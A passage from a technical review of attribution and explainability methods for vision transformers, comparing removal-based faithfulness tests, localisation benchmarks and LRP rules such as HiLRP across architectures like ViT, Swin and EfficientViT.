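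When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, it mostly kept its prediction or switched to a related class. They then tested maps from LIME by removing the highest-ranked patches and counting changed predictions. On the ResNet, its own maps did no better than random maps or maps made for a different network. On ViT-S, predictions changed fastest when patches were removed according to its own maps, followed by maps from an identical network trained from another random start. Random maps had little effect. The main comparison blacks out patches for the ResNet but drops tokens for the transformer, so it does not separate the benefit of dropping tokens from the transformer's general tolerance of missing patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples in which a ResNet-50 misclassifies masked images that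 transformers classify correctly without the masked tokens, but these are only illustrations and have the same confound.

An image with dropped tokens is still an unusual input. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, so the outline of a removed boat is still present, and most classifiers were not trained on sequences of 20 patches. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with half the patches missing, which helped the ResNet greatly but made little difference to the transformer. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, concluded that training with random masking is important for transformers too. They measured the whole distribution of class probabilities, while Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top class. A network can keep its top class while its confidence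 shifts a great deal, so tests that track confidence should be more sensitive to the problem than tests that track accuracy.

### The first comparison on ViT-B/16

Chefer and colleagues ran both orders on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet when they introduced their method. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Their scores for maps of the predicted class are below, with the difference between the two areas added:

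| Method | Positive (lower is better) | Negative (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.1 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.1 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.9 |
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM on attention rows | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.5 |
| Plain LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.6 |

Chefer's method is the best at finding both the patches that matter most and those that matter least. Partial LRP is second at finding those that matter most, slightly ahead of rollout, but falls clearly behind rollout at finding those that matter least. Plain LRP ranks pixels hardly better than chance. As in the segmentation test, the results for plain LRP and Grad-CAM apply only to the early versions that Chefer and colleagues used.

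Rollout does well here although it ignores the class, probably because most of the photographs show one main object. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which introduces a class activation method called BiCAM, removed the 196 patches one at a time, setting each to zero, and subtracted the two areas:

| Images | Rollout | LRP | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
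| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

On the two-class sets, rollout falls far behind the other methods, probably because its map covers both objects, so the test removes evidence for both classes. BiCAM scores best in every row, but the test comes from its own paper. On ImageNet, its lead over AGCAM, an earlier class activation method for transformers, comes entirely from removing the least relevant patches first. When the most relevant patches are removed first, AGCAM does slightly better, scoring 0.161 to BiCAM's 0.165 (lower is better).

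### Learning the effect of removal

If maps are judged by removing patches, one could also build them by removing patches. Shapley values do this by averaging a patch's effect over all subsets of the other patches. With 196 patches there are $2^{196}$ subsets, so the standard method KernelSHAP samples them. In the experiments of Covert and colleagues, it still needed more than 100,000 runs of the network to converge for a single image.

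ViT Shapley, by Covert and colleagues, trains a second vision transformer to predict the Shapley values in one pass. Training doesn't require the true values. It draws a random subset of patches, adds up their predicted values, and penalises the second transformer if the sum differs from the change in the class score between the empty image and that subset. The values of all patches must add up to the full change, which resembles conservation in LRP. Covert and colleagues prove that the average error is at most a constant times the square root of the excess training loss, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds that of the true Shapley values. The constant is about 3.4 for 196 patches, but nobody can calculate the excess exactly without knowing the loss of the true values.

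Covert and colleagues compared their own method, ViT Shapley, with rollout, Grad-CAM, LRP and other baselines on ten ImageNet classes, 37 pet breeds, and X-rays of bones and joints. They report that ViT Shapley had the best overall results on insertion, deletion and several other measures. This is to be expected, because the explainer is trained on the quantity that removal tests measure. That training is appropriate if the aim is to predict what happens when patches are removed. But the training scores come from a copy of the classifier, fine-tuned to reproduce the original's full-image predictions from partial images. If the original breaks down when a patch is missing and the copy does not, the map describes the copy's behaviour rather than the original's.

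The advantage may also depend on how patches are removed. *What Helps—and What Hurts* left ViT Shapley out of its comparison because the method scored only 0.294 on the same ten ImageNet classes. Those tests set patches to zero, while ViT Shapley is trained with attention masking. However, it is hard to judge how poor 0.294 is without the other methods' scores on those ten classes.

### Testing each group of pixels alone

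Deletion removes patches in ranked order, so it measures each patch's effect only after the higher-ranked ones are gone. By the time the lowest-ranked pixels are removed, the network may no longer recognize the class, so removing them appears to have no effect, whatever they show. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which removing the top 30% of pixels lowers the network's confidence by more than 0.9. Removing more pixels after that barely changes the curve, and even a random map gets a high score.

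Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), divides the pixels into $K$ equal groups by rank and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour. For every pair of groups, it adds the difference between their total scores if the higher-scoring group also causes the larger fall in confidence, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing the result by the sum of all the differences gives a number from −1 to 1, and a random map averages 0.

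If three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each lowers the confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, the first group causes the largest fall. Its pairs with the other two therefore count +3 and +5, the differences in score. The second group has a higher score than the third but causes a smaller fall, so that pair counts −2. The coefficient is $(3 + 5 - 2)/10 = 0.6$. It depends on the size of the scores, so it can change even when their ranking doesn't. Squaring the scores to 36, 9 and 1, for example, raises it to $(27 + 35 - 8)/70 \approx 0.77$.

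Wu and colleagues had no attribution method of their own in the comparison, though they were promoting their own metric. They tested ten methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, and took their Grad-CAM from Chefer's earlier work. The averages on ImageNet are:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's simpler rule | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Chefer's method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
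| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Frozen-attention LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Plain LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Chefer's simpler rule outperforms the original at every setting, which supports the group's view that a plain classifier does not need LRP. Gradients matter much more. Adding them to the last block's attention raises the score for ten groups from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining all the blocks without gradients raises it only to 0.245. The frozen-attention rule scores close to a random map, so conserving relevance in the attention heads does not guarantee a good result here.

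The ranking also depends on the number of groups, $K$. ATTCAT, which combines attention with class activations of tokens, ranks sixth with five groups and second with 20, almost level with the leader. Wu and colleagues leave the choice of $K$ to the user, so a paper could report whichever value favors its method.

They also scored random maps on four older removal metrics, and the random maps did about as well as established methods, sometimes better. Integrated Gradients came first on the three metrics that remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and last on the one that removes the lowest-ranked first. Resolution may explain both results. A random or noisy map scatters the removed pixels over every patch and can spoil the whole image early, in either order, while a smooth map removes compact regions and leaves the rest intact. SaCo is one way to expose this. Another is to subtract the areas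 under the two removal curves, since a random map gets zero on average, but none of the four metrics does that.

Testing groups of patches one at a time can miss evidence that appears twice in the image, as can removing one part of a FunnyBirds picture at a time. Cumulative removal avoids this problem.

### Corrected gradients without attention

Mehri and colleagues also tested LibraGrad, their own method, on MLP-Mixer-L, which mixes patches with small fully connected networks. It has no attention, so any gain there has to come from LibraGrad's corrections for other parts of the network. They scored each map with four versions of the removal test, which measured either accuracy or probability for either the predicted or the true class. Random maps score about 50.

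| Method | Range of scores | With LibraGrad | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 57.1–61.8 | 69.0–79.3 | 21–28% |
| Grad-CAM+ | 59.1–64.1 | 61.9–67.8 | 5–6% |
| HiResCAM | 54.1–56.1 | 54.6–56.7 | 1% |
| Ali's LRP | 61.7–67.3 | | |

Gradient × Input gains the most from the corrections and overtakes every other method in the table. HiResCAM hardly gains, although it benefited in the localisation tests. Ali's LRP already freezes the standard deviation, so if the baseline follows the original code, the gap between it and the corrected Gradient × Input should come mainly from the treatment of GELU. However, the GELU correction made almost no difference on the transformer in Mehri's ablation. The value of a correction therefore seems to depend on the network, which counts against presenting the method as a universal improvement.

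### GradSkip and the price of a map

Buratti and colleagues tested GradSkip, their own method, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area and repeated the test with three fillings for the removed pixels. They also counted the billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) that each method needs for one map. The main results for ViT-Base are:

| Method | Mean colour | Black | Random | GFLOPs |
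|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1,003 |
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 17,809 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 85 |
| PA-LRP | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 68 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 140,927 |
| Chefer's method | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 67 |
| Frozen-attention LRP | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 67 |

MUTEX, TIS and RISE all mask parts of the input and observe the effect, which takes a lot of computation. GradSkip matches or exceeds them with about as much computation as LRP, one fourteenth of what MUTEX needs. The comparison includes Finer-CAM, a Grad-CAM variant designed to bring out what separates similar classes, but not plain Grad-CAM. GradSkip also leads on DeiT-Base, with scores of 0.46 to 0.49. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, it leads or comes close to MUTEX throughout.

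GradSkip's lead over MUTEX is smaller than the effect of tuning. Without the threshold for weak attention heads, GradSkip's score with mean colour falls from 0.45 to 0.37, level with Finer-CAM. Weighting heads by gradients alone gives 0.35. Buratti and colleagues chose both settings on the ImageNet validation set, from which the test images also come, and the reported scores are identical to the best in the search. They tuned the rival methods too, so the comparison may still be fair, but a separate set of images would have given a more reliable estimate.

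Buratti's group has no stake in the LRP variants, so its results for them are more useful. PA-LRP beats AttnLRP with all three fillings, which agrees with what Bakish and colleagues found when they introduced PA-LRP. On both ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, AttnLRP beats the frozen rule when the filling is mean colour or random pixels, but does worse when it is black. None of the three fillings drops tokens, which would most directly test whether passing relevance through the softmax helps.

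Localisation scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. On ViT-Base, the GradSkip paper reports Pointing Game scores of 0.868 for GradSkip and 0.484 for AttnLRP. Nishankar's benchmark reports 0.83 for AttnLRP on the same architecture, also using ImageNet photographs and bounding boxes. The boxes and the selection of images differ, but a gap of 35 points suggests that the two groups ran AttnLRP differently, perhaps with other settings or another way of turning signed relevance into a map. If so, AttnLRP's low removal scores in the GradSkip paper may partly reflect that difference. For segmentation with SegFormer, another transformer, the GradSkip paper reports an mIoU of 0.371 for GradSkip, 0.241 for MUTEX and 0.163 for AttnLRP.

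### A correlation no better than chance

Nishankar's benchmark of 13 methods included Faithfulness Correlation, a widely used alternative to deletion curves. It replaces a random subset of pixels, records the change in the output, and adds up the map's scores for those pixels. After repeating this 20 times for an image, it calculates the correlation between the output changes and the summed scores. A faithful map should give a high correlation, because replacing pixels with higher scores should change the output more.

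Nishankar and colleagues did not find this. Average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and networks. On ViT-B/16, they were −0.009 for AttnLRP, −0.001 for Grad-CAM and −0.023 for rollout. A Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance, gave $p = 0.57$, but included only the 11 methods that ran on all eight networks.

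The set-up makes this result unsurprising. Each step altered 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.45%. When these are scattered at random, about one pixel changes in each 256-pixel patch, which should hardly affect the classifier's output. The map's total over the altered pixels also barely varies, since any random sample of pixels from a smooth map has nearly the same sum. Correlating two nearly constant quantities over 20 trials yields mostly noise. For unrelated numbers, the expected standard deviation of the correlation is $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$ per image, and the benchmark's typical value was 0.234.

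Independent noise would not explain everything, because averages over 1,000 images should then stay within about 0.03 of zero. The fixed random seed may have produced the same pixel subsets for many images, so that chance patterns did not average out. Nishankar and colleagues stress that the null result concerns this protocol, so it does not show that all the maps are equally faithful. Larger subsets or whole patches might well reveal differences between them. In HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues report the same failure for 14 methods on ten architectures, but the two papers overlap too much for this to be independent confirmation.

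The benchmark's other removal measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time in the order the map ranks them. It came closer to showing a difference between the methods, with $p = 0.011$, or 0.055 after correcting for the five metrics tested. Nishankar and colleagues call this result inconclusive rather than null because a test on eight networks has little statistical power. The scores also change sign between networks. Grad-CAM scores 0.229 on ResNet-50, 0.013 on ViT-B/16 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

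### Four ways to mask a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, varied the removal method while keeping the network and the maps the same. Their classifier labels MRI scans of a breast as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. It reads each slice with a vision transformer and combines the slices with another. They had no method of their own to promote. Their Grad-CAM treats patch tokens as spatial features, although the paper does not name the layer. The deletion areas for some of the methods are below (lower is better):

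| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

With black masks, which set patches to a value far below any in the scans, a random map does about as well as any other and better than HiResCAM. The first few black patches probably destroy the prediction, wherever they are. All the areas in that column are close to one third, which would be the average confidence over the three classes if the classifier gave the same answer to every scan it no longer recognised. With attention masking, the random map's area rises to 0.512, and the real maps' areas clearly differ from it.

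In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Gradient Attention Rollout, which adds gradients to rollout, and Grad-CAM take the top two places in every column, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. The choice of mask affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the removal method. Some details lower in the ranking are uncertain, because one table gives GMAR an area of 0.412 with attention masking and another gives about 0.445 for the same test.

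HiResCAM's result counts against the argument that elementwise multiplication describes contributions better than averaged gradients. That argument holds for small changes to a patch, but deletion removes the whole patch. On this network, at least, Grad-CAM's averaging also seems to help more by smoothing the map than it hurts by discarding detail.

The study also asked how much of the advantage of gradient methods comes from knowing the class. To find out, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, and repeated the test with attention masking:

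| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention rollout | | 0.413 |
| Last-layer attention | | 0.407 |

Without class information, Grad-CAM falls behind plain attention and comes close to the random map's 0.512. The gap between Grad-CAM and rollout in an ordinary deletion test may therefore reflect access to the class more than how well either method traces information through the network. Averaging absolute gradients also damages Grad-CAM in other ways, so the change from 0.336 to 0.475 is probably an upper estimate of what class information contributes. The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier labelled 57% of them correctly.

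## Transformers without a class token

ViT-B/16 keeps the same 196 patch tokens from the first block to the last and computes the class scores from an extra class token. Many later vision transformers instead shrink the grid of tokens in stages, as convolutional networks do, and average the final grid before computing the class scores. Grad-CAM suits this design, but attention rollout and the published LRP rules don't directly apply to it.

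### Four ways to make attention cheaper

Cutting an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 4 by 4 pixels gives a 56 by 56 grid of 3,136 tokens. A single attention matrix over all of them would have almost ten million entries.

Swin divides the grid into windows of 7 by 7 tokens, and each token attends only to the 49 tokens in its own window. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that this number is the same for any image size, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. Alternate blocks shift the windows so that neighbouring ones can exchange information. The shift is cyclic, so tokens pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. *Comparison of Image Processing Models in Quark Gluon Jet Classification* (2026) explains that a mask stops tokens from attending to regions that are neighbours only because of this wrap-around. Between stages, patch merging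 combines each 2 by 2 group of tokens into one wider token, and three mergings leave a 7 by 7 grid.

PVT-v2 lets every token attend to the whole image, but computes the keys and values from a smaller copy of the grid. MaxViT attends first within local blocks and then across a sparse grid of tokens spread over the image. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which has no softmax. With a simple non-negative function $\phi$, such as ReLU, the output for token $i$ is

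$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)}$$

The two sums over $j$ are the same for every token, so the network computes them once and never forms a matrix of weights between tokens.

### What each method is missing

| | Rollout needs one square matrix over all tokens, and a class row | AttnLRP needs softmax attention and a rule for every other layer | Grad-CAM needs a spatial feature map |
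|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | One matrix per window | Softmax present, other rules missing | 7 by 7 |
| PVT-v2 | More queries than keys | Softmax present, other rules missing | 7 by 7 |
| MaxViT | Separate matrices for blocks and grid | Softmax present, other rules missing | 7 by 7 |
| EfficientViT | No matrix computed | No softmax | 7 by 7 |

In their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues therefore left the cells for rollout and AttnLRP blank on all of these networks. The cells are blank more because no rules have been published than because the methods can't be applied. For rollout on Swin, one could place the window matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix, treat patch merging as an average of four tokens, and average the final rows instead of reading a class row. *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) tried something similar with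 Chefer's simpler rule. The matrices change size between layers, so they have to be matched up before multiplying, and the simplest way of doing this put all the attention in the four corners of the image.

Before HiLRP appeared, *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) had also applied LRP to a weather model built from Swin blocks. It explicitly undoes each cyclic shift so that relevance returns to the right place on the map. At skip connections, it gives each branch half of the relevance. This conserves the total but, like rollout's fixed identity matrix, ignores how much each branch contributed.

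Grad-CAM can be applied to Swin without a new rule. Swin's class score is a linear function of the averaged final tokens, as the original class activation map required. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's value for each of the 49 positions is therefore that position's contribution to the score, excluding the bias. The generic LRP rule assigns each position this same value as its relevance, so the two families of methods agree at this layer. Grad-CAM then enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. LRP instead continues backward through the earlier layers, tracing where each cell's content came from.

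### Grad-CAM across eight networks

The benchmark's localisation results test whether Grad-CAM can afford to stop there. The table adds VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, and MobileViT-v2, a hybrid of convolutions and attention:

| Network | Grad-CAM, Pointing Game (box) | Grad-CAM, energy on the object (mask) | VarGrad, energy on the object (mask) |
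|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, the peak of the Grad-CAM map always falls inside the object's bounding box, but only about half of the map's energy is on the object. In the HiLRP paper, Grad-CAM's maps on Swin had a correlation of 0.72 with a central blob used as a control.

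The failure on EfficientViT-B2 shows up on both measures. The network does produce a 7 by 7 feature map, but Nishankar and colleagues argue that the final features are too uniform to show where the object is, because linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image. To check this, they measured the variation in feature strength across the grid as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Over 20 images, this ratio was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin.

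Nearly uniform features can still give a sharp map. Suppose one channel is 10, 10, 10 and 11 at four positions, another is 10 at all four, and their weights are 1 and −1. The map is 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a 10% difference in one channel determines where it peaks. Grad-CAM's maps are more concentrated on EfficientViT-B2 (coefficient 0.75) than on Swin-B (0.46).

Other methods do find the object on this network. In the Pointing Game, SmoothGrad scores 0.92 and occlusion scores 0.88. Occlusion slides a grey square over the image and records the drop in the network's score. The network evidently uses the object's pixels, but a cell in its final grid no longer shows which part of the image its content came from.

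The role of linear attention is less clear. PVT-v2 also lets every token draw on the whole image, but Grad-CAM scores 0.84 there. Nishankar and colleagues compared the variation of the features only with Swin's, so their comparison does not show whether this variation predicts Grad-CAM's score on the other networks. A nonlinear layer between the final features and the average could also contribute, because it would make Grad-CAM's averaging lose information.

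The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, and they draw conclusions only about the direction of each failure. The gap between EfficientViT-B1, with 9 million parameters, and B2, with 24 million, may be partly due to size.

VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks when scored against masks, but it can be very unstable. Its Max-Sensitivity is 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2. A few extreme images dominate the Swin-B average, as Nishankar and colleagues note. They also hypothesize that noise moves tokens across the borders of Swin's windows, but noise changes pixel values and not positions, so every token stays in its window. VarGrad is also unstable on ViT-B/16, which has no windows, with a Max-Sensitivity of 16.4.

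### How well do rankings transfer?

Nishankar and colleagues measured how well a ranking of methods on one network holds on another. They ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network and correlated the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), compared with an expected average of zero for shuffled rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. They conclude that rankings transfer weakly.

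Most of the weakness in these correlations comes from two methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The published scores for the 11 methods that ran on every network reproduce both correlations. Leaving out these two methods raises the average correlation from 0.35 to about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to about 0.87. The other nine methods, which use gradients or mask the input, keep much of their order across networks. The results better support a warning about class activation maps on unfamiliar architectures than a general claim that rankings do not transfer.

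Another comparison suggests that Grad-CAM's performance depends on how a network reads out its answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* trained four networks to classify defects on semiconductor wafers and paired each with the explanation method that seemed to suit it. ViT-Tiny with rollout had a deletion area of 0.211 (lower is better). Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks, all with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The paper argues that Swin, though a transformer, belongs with the convolutional networks here because it also ends in a spatial feature map.

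A simpler explanation for Swin's poor score is low resolution. The wafer images measured 64 by 64 pixels, so Swin's final grid was 2 by 2 and Grad-CAM could distinguish only four regions, while rollout ranked 256 patches. When the test filled removed pixels with a blur instead of zeros, the order of the networks reversed. With RISE, which treats every network as a black box, all four networks had areas of about 0.1. The comparison therefore shows that Grad-CAM can run on Swin, but provides little evidence of how well it works.

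### How HiLRP covers new kinds of attention

HiLRP, which Nishankar's group released in September 2026, continues backward from the final grid to the pixels. Instead of deriving rules for each architecture, it sorts every operation into one of four types:

| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Patch merging, convolutions, the layers that compute values | Divide relevance by contribution, with extra emphasis on positive weights |
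| Product of two activations | Queries with keys, attention weights with values | Treat one factor as a constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation, the denominator of linear attention | Treat the divisor or gate as a constant |
| Reindexing | Dividing tokens into windows, cyclic shifts, splitting heads | Return each relevance to the position its value came from |

If each rule conserves relevance, any sequence of them does too. Supporting a new network then only requires assigning its modules to the four types.

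In a Swin block, the relevance pass treats the attention weights as constants, so a token's relevance moves only to the 49 tokens in its window. Reversing the window division and the cyclic shift restores the original token order without losing any relevance, because each output has exactly one input. HiLRP computes relevance as a gradient times a value, so automatic differentiation already handles this reordering correctly.

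Patch merging joins four neighbouring tokens into one long vector and applies a linear map, so the relevance of the merged token has to be divided among the four. PVT-v2 shrinks its keys and values with a convolution, which is also a linear map on neighbouring tokens, and HiLRP uses the same rule for both. It multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$, leaves the negative weights as they are, and then applies the generic rule with a stabiliser to the new weights. It normally uses $\gamma = 0.25$, which makes the maps less noisy.

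Suppose four patches with one channel each have the values 4, 2, −2 and 2 and the weights 1, −1, 1 and 1. The merged token is $4 - 2 - 2 + 2 = 2$, and a relevance of 6 arrives at it:

| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, $\gamma = 0$ | 12 | −6 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| HiLRP, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 10 | −4 | −5 | 5 | 6 |
| Positive weights only | 6 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 6 |

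All three rules conserve relevance, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the shares smaller. Patches 2 and 3 lower the merged value by the same amount, but HiLRP treats them differently because it uses the sign of the weight rather than the sign of the contribution. The HiLRP paper describes the last rule as dividing relevance according to positive contributions, which would be true only if no activation were negative.

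### Does the relevance add up?

Nishankar's group checked conservation in two ways. In small reference versions of several attention types, computed in high precision, the error was around $10^{-11}$, which confirms the algebra. In pretrained networks, the program adds up the relevance at the patch embedding and after each stage, then divides each sum by the class score. A value of 1 means no relevance has been lost.

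The comparison with AttnLRP keeps that method's rules unchanged and leaves the unfamiliar operations to ordinary gradients. These are the results on 100 ImageNet-S images, with the retained relevance measured near the input:

| Network | Retained, AttnLRP | Retained, HiLRP | Pointing Game, AttnLRP | Pointing Game, HiLRP | Pointing Game, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
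| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The zeros come from normalisation layers that the unmodified method leaves uncorrected. HiLRP avoids the zeros, but its values of 0.13 and 0.16 are hard to call conservation. By the standard Nishankar's group used to reject AttnLRP's softmax rule, which retained 0.29, HiLRP's maps for MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B1 do not decompose the score either.

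HiLRP's advantage over Grad-CAM on two of the networks is well supported. On 1,000 images it scored 0.936 against 0.518 on EfficientViT-B2, and 0.958 against 0.846 on PVT-v2. With photographs from PASCAL VOC, a second dataset, the scores were 0.820 against 0.582 and 0.865 against 0.621. Pointing at the centre of every ImageNet-S picture would have scored 0.97, however, so the more informative measure is the share of relevance inside the object's box beyond what a uniform map would have:

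| Network | HiLRP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.211 | 0.124 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.200 | −0.049 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.203 | 0.217 |
| Central blob, no network | 0.137 | 0.137 |

HiLRP beats the blob on all four networks, while Grad-CAM beats it on only two. Grad-CAM is still slightly better than HiLRP on Swin-B, where the final grid suits Grad-CAM.

HiLRP is also fairly stable on Swin. When Nishankar's group shifted images by whole windows, HiLRP's maps moved with the images (rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map).

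### Did conservation improve the scores?

Making a map's total relevance match the class score cannot by itself improve its localisation score. For example, dividing AttnLRP's Swin map by 3.08 would correct its total without moving its peak. Conservation can improve localisation only if the rules that restore the total also place relevance more accurately.

HiLRP's rules for resolution changes, normalisation and activation functions seem to have helped on PVT-v2, where the Pointing Game score rose from 0.80 to 0.98. The comparison adds all the rules at once, so it cannot show which of them helped. Across networks, the share of relevance retained does not predict the score. HiLRP retains 0.77 of the relevance on Swin-B and 0.13 on EfficientViT-B1, but scores 0.96 on both.

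Nishankar's group tested this more directly on ViT-B, where they changed only the treatment of the softmax. The rule that conserves less relevance scored 0.90, compared with 0.70 for the frozen rule. They say the frozen rule scored lower because it avoids counting a shortcut through the class token twice. But DeiT-B also classifies from a class token, and HiLRP scores 0.90 on it with the frozen rule.

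The case for HiLRP therefore rests on its wide coverage and its results on PVT-v2 and EfficientViT. Its corrections are an improvement because they prevent relevance from vanishing at the normalisation layers, but the tests give no evidence that a map that retains more of the score locates the object better.
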